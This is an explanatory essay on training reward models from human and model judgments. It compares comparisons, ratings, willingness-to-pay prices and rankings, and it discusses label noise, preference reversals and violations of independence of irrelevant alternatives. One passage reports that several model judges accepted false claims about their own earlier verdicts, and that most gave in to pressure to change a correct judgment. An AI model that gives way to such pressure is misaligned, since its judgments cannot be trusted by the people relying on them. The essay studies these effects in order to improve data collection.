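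| Comparisons with 20% flipped | 0.67 | 66% | 77% |
| Choices using the rating weights | −2.0 | 88% | 23% |

Random flips have no effect on accuracy if the test labels are clean, but accuracy falls to 66% if the test labels contain the same errors. A developer who has never seen the original labels can't tell whether the labelers were careless or the answers were close in quality.

The reversal is even harder to detect. The model in the last row ranks the answers in the opposite order from the comparisons, yet it does best on its own kind of label. Similarly, if a model judge gives too much weight to a confident tone when comparing answers, its held-out comparisons will contain the same bias, and a reward model that learns the bias will score well on them. The conflict could be detected only with labels collected in another format.

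Randomly flipped labels reduce accuracy much more in some experiments than in others. *PaTaRM* (2025) trained a reward model to pick the better of two answers. By the end of training, its accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark was 86.5% with clean labels and 87.2% with a fifth of them flipped. It fell to chance only when half were flipped. But when Nishimori and colleagues trained a small network to pick the larger of two handwritten digits, flipping 20% of the labels cut its accuracy on clean pairs from 89.8% to 73.9%. They trained for a hundred passes over the data, so the network may have memorized the wrong labels. Other loss functions made it much more robust.

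Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that wrong scores do little harm on answers that the language model almost never writes. Their measures, which take this into account, usually predicted the results of training better than accuracy did, though sometimes only weakly. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) adds that two reward models with the same accuracy can push a language model in different directions if they make mistakes on different pairs. Accuracy is more useful when the reward model is used to pick the best of several answers, known as best-of-n. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that scores on its benchmark strongly predicted how well reward models did in best-of-n, while the results of further training also depended on whether the reward model and the language model came from the same family.

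### Choices that people and models didn't make

Wu studied what happens when a label doesn't match the choice a labeler made. In the first experiment, 50 people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. After four of those choices, Wu showed them the answer they had rejected, described it as their selection, and asked them to explain why it was better. Participants pointed out only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

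The explanations suggest that people remembered more than the 91% implies. In 34.5% of cases, people described the answer they had originally chosen, even though the page showed the other one. They clearly defended the swapped answer in only 21% of cases, and in another 35.5% their explanations were too vague to match to either answer. One person had chosen an answer about how Lucifer became associated with Venus, then praised the swapped answer for being "specific and accurate" even though it called Lucifer a planet.

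Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant explicitly said they noticed it. Some may have noticed and kept quiet, since 40% showed some awareness of the swaps. The page also hid the other answer, which made checking harder. The experiment still shows that developers can't rely on labelers to catch a wrongly recorded choice, even seconds later. It doesn't show that anyone's preference changed, because nobody had to choose again.

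Next, Wu tested whether model judges would do better. Fifteen models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1, each compared 200 pairs and explained their choices. The experimenter then calmly told the model it had made the opposite choice and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, while the other six accepted it 4.1 to 33.0% of the time.

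The models could still see their earlier explanations, so they could notice the false claim by doing little more than rereading. When the first reply contained only the choice, four models accepted the false claim significantly more often, with DeepSeek-R1's rate rising from 1.5% to 51.7%. But six models still caught nearly every false claim, so they didn't depend on their earlier explanations.

Social pressure had a much larger effect. In another condition, the experimenter correctly identified the model's choice but said that the other answer was much better and that the model should reconsider. Across 13 models, the median model gave in 91.4% of the time; a coding error spoiled the condition for the other two. This result is a good reason not to express an opinion while collecting judgments, but it has less bearing on ordinary data collection, where a judge gives each verdict in a separate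 call and nobody argues with it.

### Reward models trained on swapped labels

Wu's third experiment measured the effect of wrong labels on training. Wu swapped the winner and loser in 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the 160,800 training comparisons in HH-RLHF, then used the Bradley–Terry loss to train two reward models, DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion). Wu left the test comparisons unchanged.

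The average margin, meaning the winner's score minus the loser's, fell by half when about 16% of the labels were swapped for DeBERTa and 33% for Gemma. Accuracy changed much less. For DeBERTa, the drops were:

| Labels swapped | Loss of accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 |
| 20% | 2.5 |
| 30% | 4.5 |
| 50% | 17.4 |

These losses look small partly because DeBERTa had little accuracy to lose. It fell to chance at 50%, which means the clean model was only about 17 points better than guessing. DeBERTa had lost about a quarter of that advantage at 30%, and roughly a ninth around the point where the margin halved.

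Bradley–Terry training is supposed to shrink margins when labels are less reliable, so the smaller margin is not in itself a failure. By the formula for random flips, a margin of 1.2 should halve when 23% of labels are flipped, and a margin of 3 should halve when 15% are. DeBERTa's 16% is in that range. Gemma kept more of its margin than the formula predicts, perhaps because it was overconfident.

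When trained with 10% of labels swapped, DeBERTa picked a different winner from the model trained on clean labels on 11% of test pairs, although its accuracy was less than one point lower. Some of those differences would probably have appeared between two clean models trained from different random starting points. The correlation between an answer's length and its score also rose, from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 with 30% swapped. In theory, random errors should leave the order of each pair unchanged, but a model trained on a weak signal may rely more on length, which can change the order.

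It also mattered which labels were wrong. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal in both models, while swapping them on the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. This is surprising because a wrong label on a clear pair should conflict more sharply with the rest of the data. The result needs repeating, but if it holds, it matters for reversals because they are also most likely when two options are close. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compared several ways of correcting for flipped labels and found that none could undo flips on close pairs.

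Finally, Wu used the reward models to choose the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. Choosing with the clean model improved quality by 0.335 points, while choosing with the model trained on 50% swapped labels was no better than choosing at random. But Wu measured quality with the clean reward model, which gave models trained on similar labels an advantage. The corrupted models' own scores kept rising as they had more answers to choose from, but this would happen even if the scores were meaningless, because the highest of 64 scores is at least as high as the highest of any 32 of them.

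Nishimori and colleagues found a smaller effect with direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Flipping 40% of the HH-RLHF labels lowered the trained model's win rate against reference answers from 84.5% to 79.6%, as judged by GPT-4o-mini.

### What carries over to reversals

Wu's experiments used swapped labels, not preference reversals between formats. A swapped label marks the rejected answer as preferred, whereas in a reversal the comparison and the ratings can both accurately record what the labeler said. The 16% and 33% figures therefore don't show how many reversals a dataset can tolerate.

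The weakness of held-out accuracy carries over, since accuracy can stay almost the same while a reward model's preferences reverse on many pairs. Labelers also seem unlikely to report their own reversals. If people often don't notice when a page misstates a choice they just made, they probably won't notice that a comparison contradicts ratings they gave last week.

The margin is less useful for detecting reversals than for detecting swapped labels. A developer with a clean reference model can detect random swaps because they shrink the margin. In the two-answer example, though, a dataset made up entirely of comparisons gives the full gap of 1.2 and the highest accuracy any model could reach on that pair. Neither number shows a problem, even though the labeler would rate B higher.

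## Training on ratings and stated values

A reward model trained on ratings learns to predict the number a labeler would give an answer. Ratings show how far apart two answers are, which a plain comparison doesn't, but training on them relies on stronger assumptions about how labelers use numbers.

### Predicting the number

Developers usually train such a model by regression. The model reads a prompt and one answer and produces a score, and the loss measures how far that score is from the labeler's rating:

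loss = (score − rating)²

If three labelers rate an answer 3, 4 and 5, a score of 4 gives the lowest average loss. With enough data, the model learns the average rating for each kind of answer.

Averaging ratings only makes sense if the steps on the scale are equal. Suppose everyone rates one answer 3, while half the labelers rate another answer 1 and half rate it 5. Both average 3, so the reward model scores them equally. But if labelers think of the step from 4 to 5 as twice as big as the others, each 5 should count as a 6, and the second answer should score higher, with an average of 3.5.

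Labelers also have to use the scale in the same way, or the model can learn the wrong order when a strict labeler rates the better answer and a lenient one rates the worse. Having one labeler rate both answers helps, because strictness then lowers both scores. Whole groups of labelers can differ too. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked labelers how much better one answer was than another. Verdicts from one company's labelers clustered around "better," while another company's clustered around no preference. The companies may have trained their labelers differently, although the prompts also differed.

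The last assumption is that a rating doesn't depend on what the labeler saw before. Someone who has just read three terrible answers may give a mediocre one a 4, but regression uses that 4 as if it depended only on the answer.

### The two answers under ratings

In the two-answer example, the labeler gives the accurate answer, A, a rating of 6 and the detailed answer, B, a rating of 7. A reward model trained on many such ratings learns to give half a point per unit of accuracy and half a point per unit of detail, so it scores B one point higher. A developer who samples both answers and keeps the one with the higher score would keep B using this model, but A using the model trained on comparisons.

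The two reward models also disagree about answers that nobody has rated. The one trained on ratings gives a higher score to an answer that loses one unit of accuracy if it gains more than one unit of detail, while the one trained on comparisons does so only if the gain is more than 2.3 units. Language models trained against these two reward models would learn to write differently.

Random mistakes don't change the order here either. If a fifth of the ratings were random clicks on a ten-point scale, the averages would move to 5.9 and 6.7, and B would still lead by 0.8. Testing the model on new ratings wouldn't reveal the conflict, because B would get higher ratings there too.

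### What ratings add

A labeler who rates two answers 5 and 1 expresses a stronger preference than one who rates them 5 and 4, but a plain comparison records the same win in both cases. Ratings also record ties. Developers who train on comparisons often discard pairs without a clear winner, but a reward model trained by regression on ratings can still learn from a pair in which both answers received a 3.

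Ratings are also easy to reuse. Ten ratings are enough to order ten answers, apart from ties, while comparing every pair takes 45 judgments. A rating can also be interpreted without reference to other answers. Wang and colleagues' *HelpSteer2-Preference* recommends regression models for filtering training data because a developer can keep every answer that scores above, say, 3 out of 4. The paper's best Bradley–Terry model gave answers on one benchmark scores from −33.5 to 2.7, and a score of −15 was about as likely to belong to a winner as to a loser, so such scores are useful only for comparing answers to the same prompt.

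### What ratings lose

A five-point scale can't directly record a difference of half a point, but a little noise in the ratings can help. If 40% of one answer's ratings are 5s and 20% of another's are, with the rest 4s, the averages differ by 0.2, and a reward model can learn the difference. If a judge gives both answers a 4 every time, the averages are the same and the reward model can't learn a difference from them.

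*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* measures how much this can hurt answer selection. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbot answers. It could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values, so 67% of pairs tied. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. The overall correlation was higher because it also reflected differences in answer quality between prompts, which don't help in choosing among answers to one prompt. Picking the highest-scoring answer, with ties broken at random, achieved only 21% of the improvement over a random pick that perfect selection would have.

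In a separate test, GPT-5 compared pairs of answers directly. In 3,662 pairs, it had given both answers the same score although the reference scores favored one. The direct comparison picked the favored answer in 78.5% of these pairs. The rate was 66.3% when the reference scores were close and 94.1% when they were far apart. So GPT-5 could tell many of these answers apart even though it had scored them the same.

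Judges were worse at picking the best of four answers when they compared all six pairs than when they scored each answer. GPT-5 achieved 68.6% of the possible improvement with comparisons and 79.8% with scores, while GPT-4.1-mini achieved 12.3% and 26.2%. These tests used only 40 and 100 prompts, and GPT-5's result with scores was so far above the 21% in the main experiment that the conditions must have differed in other ways. Averaging five scores per answer reduced ties for first place from 99% of prompts to 29%, but raised accuracy only from 48.4% to 51.4%.

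### Ratings and comparisons of the same answers

*HelpSteer2-Preference* tests whether ratings or comparisons train a better reward model when the prompts and answers are the same. Labelers rated helpfulness and four other qualities, and in the comparisons they said whether one answer was slightly better, better or much better. They could reject both answers but couldn't call a tie. Wang and colleagues then removed outlying labels, pairs with large disagreements and pairs with no overall winner, which left 7,118 comparisons. This filtering raised agreement between labelers from 0.49 to 0.88, on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so the reward models learned from unusually clean data.

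Wang and colleagues tried two ways of including the strength of a preference in Bradley–Terry training. They numbered the three strengths m = 1, 2 and 3:

margin loss = −log P(winner over loser), after subtracting m from the gap

scaled loss = −m × log P(winner over loser)

The margin version pushes for a larger gap between the two answers' scores when the preference is stronger, while the scaled version counts a strong preference two or three times. If labelers call an answer "much better" and the model scores it 1 point higher than the other, the margin loss is 2.13 and the scaled loss is 0.94, so the margin version penalizes this correct prediction more heavily.

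They trained every model from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and tested it on RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher:

| Training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Regression on all five ratings | 92.4 |
| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Bradley–Terry, ignoring strength | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry, margin loss | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry, scaled loss | 92.7 |
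| Helpfulness regression, then scaled Bradley–Terry | 93.7 |
| Helpfulness regression, then ratings converted to pairs | 92.9 |
| Scaled Bradley–Terry, then helpfulness regression | 92.2 |

The best regression model and the best model trained only on comparisons scored nearly the same on RewardBench, at 93.0 and 92.7. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format doesn't matter much as long as training uses all the information in the labels. That is reasonable for these data, but the labelers gave their ratings and comparisons together and the two matched closely, so there were probably few reversals for either model to learn. Ratings collected one answer at a time might have produced a much larger difference. Also, RewardBench tests comparisons, so it can't show whether a model's scores match separate ratings.

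The combined method trains on helpfulness ratings first and then on comparisons with the scaled loss. It reached 93.7, or 94.1 after Wang and colleagues pushed the model's weights further in the direction they had moved during the second stage. Replacing the real comparisons with ones converted from ratings brought no improvement over regression alone, which suggests that the real comparisons contained information the ratings lacked. Real comparisons also helped when they trained language models with direct preference optimization, raising the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark judged by GPT-4, from 38.1% to 40.4%. Converted ratings lowered it to 32.6%.

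The differences between reward models are less certain. RewardBench has 2,985 items, so a score near 93 has a standard error of about half a point. Wang and colleagues also used RewardBench to choose which version of each model to report. When they removed training prompts that overlapped with the benchmark, the score of 93.7 fell to 93.3.

### Later reward models

The combined model ranked first among more than 140 reward models on RewardBench on October 1, 2024. *HelpSteer3-Preference*, from the same NVIDIA laboratory, says RewardBench is no longer relevant because the best models score above 95% and formatting gives away some of the right answers. On RM-Bench, a harder benchmark, the combined model scored 70.7%. On items where the wrong answer was longer or more heavily formatted than the right one, it scored 48.0%, slightly worse than guessing.

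Many newer reward models are generative: they write out an assessment before giving a score. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, the best generative model scored 84.2% on RM-Bench, compared with 82.4% for the best Bradley–Terry model, but needed more than 100 times as much computation per judgment.

NVIDIA has since combined the formats in a single judgment. The reward model in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) takes two answers, generates an analysis of their strengths and weaknesses, and gives each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5. It then compares them on a scale from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). Training penalizes each point of error equally across all three numbers.

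When the developers used this reward model to train a language model, the comparison served only to break ties. If c is the comparison and the two scores are equal:

first score = score + (3.5 − c)

second score = score − (3.5 − c)

If two answers both score 4, their scores change to 4.5 and 3.5 when the comparison score c is 3, and to 5.5 and 2.5 when c is 2. If the answers score 4 and 3 and the comparison favors the second answer, the comparison has no effect. A strict contradiction within a single judgment would therefore go unnoticed. Developers could easily count these contradictions, because the model already produces all three numbers.

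*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) keeps this design but compares every pair of sampled answers. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) compares each answer with a fixed one from another model, Gemma 4 31B, so all answers to a prompt at least have the same point of reference. It also replaces the overall score with an average of scores on separate criteria. This is similar to how Mellers and colleagues proposed that people add up attributes when rating, and it also risks being too lenient on a fatal mistake.

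A reward model can be better at comparing answers without giving better scores. *RRC* (2026) trained a generative and a conventional reward model on the same preference data. The generative one was much better at ranking answers, but most of its advantage disappeared when its scores were used to train a language model.

### The case for asking how much

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) proposes asking labelers how much they would pay for a better answer, which is the closest method in reward modeling to pricing a gamble.

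They argue that knowing only which answer to each prompt is better isn't enough to settle tradeoffs between prompts. Suppose one model corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, while another gives answers with slightly better style on two other prompts. The second model wins two of the three comparisons. But if correcting the error is worth 100 and each stylistic improvement is worth 0.2, the first model is far better overall.

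The proof generalizes this example:

1. Two models differ on two prompts, and each gives the better answer to one of them.
2. Two developers agree on which answer is better for each prompt, but they care about different prompts, so they prefer different models.
3. Their comparison data are identical.
4. Any method that uses only those data picks the same model for both developers, so it is wrong for one of them.

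The proof is correct, but it matters only if no available model gives the best answer to every prompt. Whitfill and Slocum show that training does involve such tradeoffs. After a run of direct preference optimization, the loss was higher than before on 27 of the 100 comparisons they tracked.

The Bradley–Terry model infers the size of a difference from how often labelers choose each answer. Whitfill and Slocum argue that labelers would reject an obvious spelling mistake and dangerous medical advice almost every time, so the two would look equally important. Most datasets also contain only one comparison per pair. I find this a convincing case for recording how strong a preference is, but it doesn't show that strength has to be recorded as a price. Labels such as "much better" also record strength, and they seem to have helped in *HelpSteer2-Preference*.

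If w is the price a labeler would pay to move from the worse answer to the better one, the new loss is:

loss = (better score − worse score − w)²

Whitfill and Slocum prove that, with enough data, a reward model trained this way leads to the best available language model. The proof assumes that each stated price equals the true difference in value, and preference reversals are evidence against that assumption.

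### Collecting and using the prices

Whitfill and Slocum showed labelers two answers and asked them to put the better one on top and enter the most they would pay to get it instead of the other. No money changed hands. Some labels used a reference improvement as the unit instead of money. Five labelers supplied more than 25,000 judgments, which reportedly took only 6 to 10% longer than just choosing the better answer. Each training example was labeled by one person. On a small set used to check agreement, labelers agreed about 67% of the time. Whitfill and Slocum divided each labeler's values by their standard deviation to adjust for differences in how people used the money scale.

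Some of the values were sensible. For a prompt about common data structures, a labeler valued a chatbot's full answer 6.34 higher than a reply that was only a spreadsheet error. A more formal explanation of "nuclear family" was worth just 0.13 more than a chattier one.

In the most direct test, Whitfill and Slocum compared standard direct preference optimization with a version that used labelers' prices. Labelers judged answers to three prompts, then chose between two models that differed only on those prompts. The price-based version favored a model the labeler liked at least as much as the other in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for the standard version. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the rates were 91.7% for the price-based version and 33.3% for the standard one. This is good evidence that the prices contained information about tradeoffs, though labelers may have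 remembered their prices when they chose. Whitfill and Slocum also expanded this version of the experiment after trying several and seeing promising results, so the effect may be somewhat overstated.

They then trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on the full dataset. The table gives the share of held-out pairs on which each trained model favored the answer the labeler preferred:

| Pairs counted | Trained on order | Trained on prices |
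|---|---|---|
| All, equally | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| All, weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Better in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Better in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |

Using prices seems to have made the model weigh substance more and style less, as intended, but neither model did much better than guessing overall. The results also depended heavily on how strongly training penalized the model for moving away from its starting point. With a weaker penalty, the unweighted figures were 50.0% and 65.0%, and with a stronger one, both were 34.0%. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, the win rate rose from 3.8% to 5.9%. Whitfill and Slocum give no margins of error.

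The benefit was larger in a simulation, where the price-based method achieved a 50% higher average reward than standard training. But the simulation used the exact differences between a reward model's scores in place of human prices, which are much noisier. Standard training received only the winner of each comparison.

### Whether these prices could reverse

Scale compatibility predicts that labelers will be willing to pay too much for improvements that are easy to express in money, relative to what they would choose. For example, they might overvalue an answer that finds a flight for $40 less, compared with a more honest or tactful answer, because the saving is already in dollars. This would resemble what Irwin and colleagues found with air quality and consumer goods.

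The labeling screen prevents the simplest kind of reversal. In the gambling experiments, people priced each bet alone and could give a higher price to the one they had rejected. Here, labelers choose first and then price the improvement, so the price can't contradict the choice for that pair. Seeing both answers should also make omissions and errors easier to notice. Labelers also give a buying price, which produced fewer reversals than selling prices in Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments.

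But preventing a contradiction on the screen doesn't show that separate prices would agree with the choice. It also doesn't keep prices consistent between prompts, as Whitfill and Slocum need them to be. Labelers price each improvement without seeing the others. A labeler might offer $5 for the cheaper flight and $2 for correcting a dosage in a medical answer, perhaps because the labeler isn't ill, but choose the correction if only one improvement were possible. A reward model trained on those prices would rank the cheaper flight above the correction.

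Uncertainty could cause a similar problem if it pulls prices toward the middle of the plausible range, as Shubatt and Yang propose. Labelers might then price a trivial correction to a technical proof too high and a crucial one too low.

The three-prompt experiment partly tests for these problems, because labelers chose between bundles of improvements they had already priced. The high agreement is encouraging, but it doesn't distinguish improvements that are easy to price from those that aren't. In a better test, labelers would price improvements on different prompts, then return days later to choose between pairs of them. Half the pairs would match a money-saving improvement against one in honesty or safety. If scale compatibility matters, the prices should favor the money-saving improvements more often than the choices do, and the gap should shrink when labelers state values in a unit other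 than money.

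## Training on rankings of several answers

A labeler who ranks several answers produces many comparisons at once. Ranking four answers gives six pairs, and ranking nine gives 36. Developers can train a reward model on those pairs or on the whole order. Neither method can detect a preference reversal. In larger sets, the other answers on the screen can also change what the model learns about a given pair.

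### Splitting a ranking or fitting it whole

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used the first method for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Labelers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, with instructions that encouraged ties between answers of similar quality. The developers dropped the tied pairs and trained the reward model on all the others with the Bradley–Terry loss.

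The second method uses the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices. The labeler picks the best answer, then the best of those that remain, and so on. If s is an answer's score, the chance of the order A, C, B is:

P(A, C, B) = e^(s_A) / (e^(s_A) + e^(s_B) + e^(s_C)) × e^(s_C) / (e^(s_B) + e^(s_C))

The loss is the negative log of this probability. With only two answers, the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the developers of the early Starling models trained this way. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls such reward models a natural fit for training methods that sample and rank a group of answers to each prompt. The basic formula cannot handle ties, but *Modelling rankings in R* (Turner, van Etten and colleagues, 2018) provides an extension that can.

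Suppose the labeler from the two-answer example also sees answer C, which scores 6.5 for both accuracy and detail:

| | Value with comparison weights | Value with rating weights |
|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Answer C | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Answer B | 6.2 | 7.0 |

With the comparison weights and a slope of 2, the labeler ranks A first 54% of the time. C then beats B 65% of the time, so the order A, C, B has a probability of 0.54 × 0.65, or 35%, the highest of the six possible orders. With the rating weights, the most likely order is the reverse, B, C, A. As with pairwise training, the model could fit either set of judgments perfectly.

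### Why 36 pairs are not 36 judgments

Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, give an equivalent description of the Plackett–Luce model, in which the labeler forms one noisy impression of each answer and sorts the answers by those impressions. If noise makes the impression of A unusually good, A gains an advantage in all of its pairs.

A labeler who ranks A above C and C above B has necessarily ranked A above B. If the same labeler compared the three pairs independently, with the same probabilities, the results would form a cycle about 19% of the time. A ranking can't contain a cycle, so the lack of cycles in ranking data is no evidence that labelers are consistent.

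Treating the pairs as independent makes the learned scores look more certain than they are. For a set of K equally good answers:

true margin of error = √((K + 1)/3) × margin calculated as if the pairs were independent

The true margin of error is larger than the one calculated by treating all pairs in a ranking as independent, by a factor of about 1.3 for four answers and 1.8 for nine. The 36 pairs from a ranking of nine answers therefore give about as much information as 11 independent comparisons. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) avoids this dependence by using each answer in only one pair, but this leaves only four of the 36 pairs.

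When Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT's reward model on all the pairs shuffled together, the overlap caused it to overfit in a single pass through the data, because each answer could appear in as many as eight separate updates. They fixed this by putting all the pairs from a prompt into the same update. This improved accuracy on held-out data and saved computation, since the model had to process each answer only once. But pairs from the same prompt are still not independent, including those in held-out data, so a developer calculating the margin of error on test accuracy should use the number of prompts, rather than pairs, as the sample size.

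Splitting a ranking into pairs doesn't bias the scores if the Plackett–Luce model is correct. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that, for reward models that are linear in known features, splitting the ranking and fitting it whole both converge on the right scores, but fitting it whole is more precise. When the answers are equally good, splitting needs only about 7% more rankings to reach the same precision with sets of four answers, and 14% more with sets of nine.

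But using only some of the pairs can cause bias. Khetan and Oh explain that a developer who pairs an answer with one lower-ranked answer must pair it with every lower-ranked answer and weight those pairs equally. Keeping only the best and worst answers breaks this rule. In the three-answer example, it would train the reward model to score A above B by 1.8 instead of 1.2.

### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

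The Plackett–Luce model assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which means that adding an option doesn't change the odds between two others. In the example, A is 3.3 times as likely as B to be the labeler's first choice, whether or not C is an option.

*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong et al., 2023) shows why independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) often fails for text. Suppose half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats, so the answers "dog" and "cat" each get half the choices. If "feline" is added, dog lovers still choose "dog," but cat lovers split evenly between "cat" and "feline." The odds of "dog" over "cat" go from 1:1 to 2:1. A model that assumes IIA and gives the three answers equal scores would predict a third of the choices for each.

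This can teach a reward model the wrong order. In another of their examples, 60% of people like one kind of answer and 40% like another. Everyone sees two answers of the more popular kind and one of the less popular kind, and picks a favorite. The 60% split evenly between their two answers, so each gets 30% of the choices, while the less popular kind gets 40%. To match these shares, the reward model has to score the less popular kind higher by log(0.4/0.3), or about 0.29.

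Xu and colleagues' labelers picked only the best answer in each set. Full rankings of the same three answers lead to a different result, if people put answers they like equally in random order:

| Training data | Popular kind's lead in score |
|---|---|
| Choices between one answer of each kind | 0.41 |
| Best of three | −0.29 |
| Full rankings, Plackett–Luce | 0.69 |
| Full rankings, split into pairs | 0.41 |

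The rest of the ranking helps because people who like the popular kind put both of its answers above the unpopular one. With the full ranking, the Plackett–Luce model gets the order right but exaggerates the gap. But with one popular answer and four unpopular ones, it narrowly puts the unpopular kind ahead, while splitting the rankings into pairs still gives the popular kind a lead of 0.41. Splitting is therefore a little less precise when IIA holds but can be much safer when it doesn't.

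Xu and colleagues tentatively suggest converting best-of-set choices into pairs as well. This wouldn't help in their own example, where a popular answer beats the unpopular one in 30% of the sets and loses to it in 40%. The remaining sets contain no information about that pair, so the reward model would learn the same wrong gap of 0.29.

### A test with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answers

Xu and colleagues also trained two reward models on answers to the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 tended to give a short reply and GPT-4 a more informative one. GPT-4 also simulated the labelers, judging answers for conciseness 30% of the time and for informativeness 70% of the time. The researchers trained one reward model on 800 pairs of one GPT-3.5 answer and one GPT-4 answer, and the other on 800 sets of one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers.

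The simulated labelers chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time, both in pairs and in sets of four. The reward model trained on pairs predicted their choices on new pairs with about 70% accuracy, but the one trained on sets of four did worse than guessing. This is because the three GPT-4 answers in each set split 70% of the choices, so each got about 23%, less than the GPT-3.5 answer's 30%. With two GPT-4 answers per set, each would have gotten 35%, and the reward model should have ranked them above the GPT-3.5 answer.

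To expose the problem, the experiment used a single prompt and put three nearly interchangeable answers in every set. But such sets can also arise naturally, because developers usually sample answers from the model they are training. Xu and colleagues prove that, in their example with two kinds of answer, training on best-of-set choices fails when the popular kind makes up a smaller share of the choices than of the answers shown, counting only sets that contain both kinds. If a model writes the popular kind 80% of the time and labelers choose from sets of four, more than 66% of people must prefer that kind for training to favor it. If the model writes it 90% of the time, the threshold rises to 71%. So as the model writes the popular kind more often, this training becomes more likely to push it toward the less popular kind.

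A pair with one answer of each kind is always evenly divided, so a bare majority is enough. This is why Xu and colleagues find the flaw isn't pronounced in ordinary reward modeling from pairwise comparisons. But they show that two other training methods, inclusive learning and sequence likelihood calibration, can fail even with pairs. Both favor ideas that can be worded in many ways, so they probably favor longer answers.

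A third answer can also affect ordinary pairwise training. In a simulation in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), RLHF favored answer B over answer R when they were the only options, but switched to R when the data included a third answer, G. This can happen if, for example, B beats R 55% of the time, B beats G 60% of the time and R beats G 95% of the time. With 100 comparisons of each pair, R wins 140 in total and B wins 115, so Bradley–Terry training gives R the higher score even though most people prefer B to R.

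### How this differs from a preference reversal

In Xu and colleagues' examples, people always pick their favorite answer, and only the set of answers changes. In a preference reversal, the answers can stay the same while the type of response changes, for example from a choice to a rating.

Preference reversals and violations of independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) can each occur without the other. The labeler who ranks A, C, B satisfies IIA exactly but would rate the answers in the opposite order. The people who like dogs or cats violate IIA as a group, but each person's choices might match their own ratings perfectly. More balanced sets, or full rankings split into pairs, would help with IIA violations but not with reversals.

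Replacing pairwise comparisons with rankings of nine answers changes both the set of answers labelers see and the kind of judgment they give. Asking labelers to rate and rank the same nine answers on the same screen would isolate the effect of the judgment, and asking them to pick the best answer from sets of different sizes would isolate the effect of the set.

### Between comparing and rating

A ranking resembles a comparison because the labeler sees the answers together, but comparing them in pairs becomes laborious as the set grows. Sorting four answers takes up to five comparisons, and sorting nine can take 19 or more. If the labeler instead gives each of the nine a rough score and sorts by score, that takes only nine judgments. Zhu and colleagues cite advice not to ask people to rank more than seven options. Small sets should therefore produce rankings closer to A, C, B, and large sets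 may push labelers toward B, C, A.

InstructGPT's labelers rated each answer from 1 to 7 before ranking the whole set, so the rankings may partly repeat the ratings. Researchers could compare the two to look for reversals, although collecting them together probably hides some.

Few studies directly test ranking against the other formats, and the clearest one used a model as the judge. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rank seven answers to each of 1,000 prompts and also compare the answers in pairs. The two methods agreed on about 86% of pairs. The order in which the answers were presented probably caused some of the disagreement, because it affected direct ranking more than the other ways of judging a list that the researchers tried.

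On MT-Bench, where people had also judged the answers, GPT-4o's rankings matched the human preference 86.8% of the time. When it gave its most likely answer without reasoning first, its pairwise verdicts matched 85.6% of the time and its separate scores 80.5%. Ranking therefore looks closer to pairwise comparison than to separate scoring in this test, at least with six or seven answers. But part of the gap comes from ties, since averaging over the possible scores raised the match rate for separate scoring to 83.2%.

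A test on search results had a somewhat different outcome. *Can LLM Annotations Replace User Clicks for Learning to Rank?* (2025) found that a model matched human labels better when it graded all the documents in a list together than when it graded them one at a time. It did worse when it ranked the list directly. But the human labels were also grades, which may have favored grading.

The evidence from people is more limited. The usual reversal pattern disappeared when Alós-Ferrer and colleagues had people rank gambles in sets of six. But a gamble takes seconds to read, and six long answers would be much harder to keep in mind.

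## Choosing a format and checking a dataset for reversals

Before training on a dataset, developers can check it for reversals by having judges both rate and compare several hundred pairs of answers. If the ratings and comparisons disagree more than noise would explain, developers still have to decide what the reward should follow, because the check can't show which format is right.

### Running the check

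1. Choose two attributes that often conflict, such as accuracy and detail, and find pairs in which each answer is better on one of them. Include some pairs in which one answer is better on both.
2. Write down which attribute should count for more in comparisons than in ratings.
3. Have the same judges rate the answers one at a time and compare them in pairs, in separate sessions.
4. Repeat part of each task.
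5. Count ties separately from strict contradictions.
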